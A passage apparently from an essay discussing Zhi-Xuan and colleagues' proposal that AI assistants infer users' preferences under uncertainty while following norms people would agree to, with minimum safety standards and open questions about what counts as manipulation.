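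This keeps more of Russell's programme than the paper's title suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a good assistant, first, not to presume to know what its user wants, and they cite the original paper on assistance games for this. The assistant still has to learn the user's preferences from what she says and does, and it treats them as evidence about how to serve her well, within limits that other people have helped to set.

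But people may not agree on the limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines could follow norms that people *would* agree to, and that groups who disagree could run separate systems when these hardly affect anyone else. For systems that do affect others, they hope for at least minimum safety standards. Predicting what people would agree to requires a model of how they reason and bargain, so machines would still have to infer what people want from imperfect evidence. The rule against manipulation also requires someone to say which kinds of influence are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that this is not obvious.
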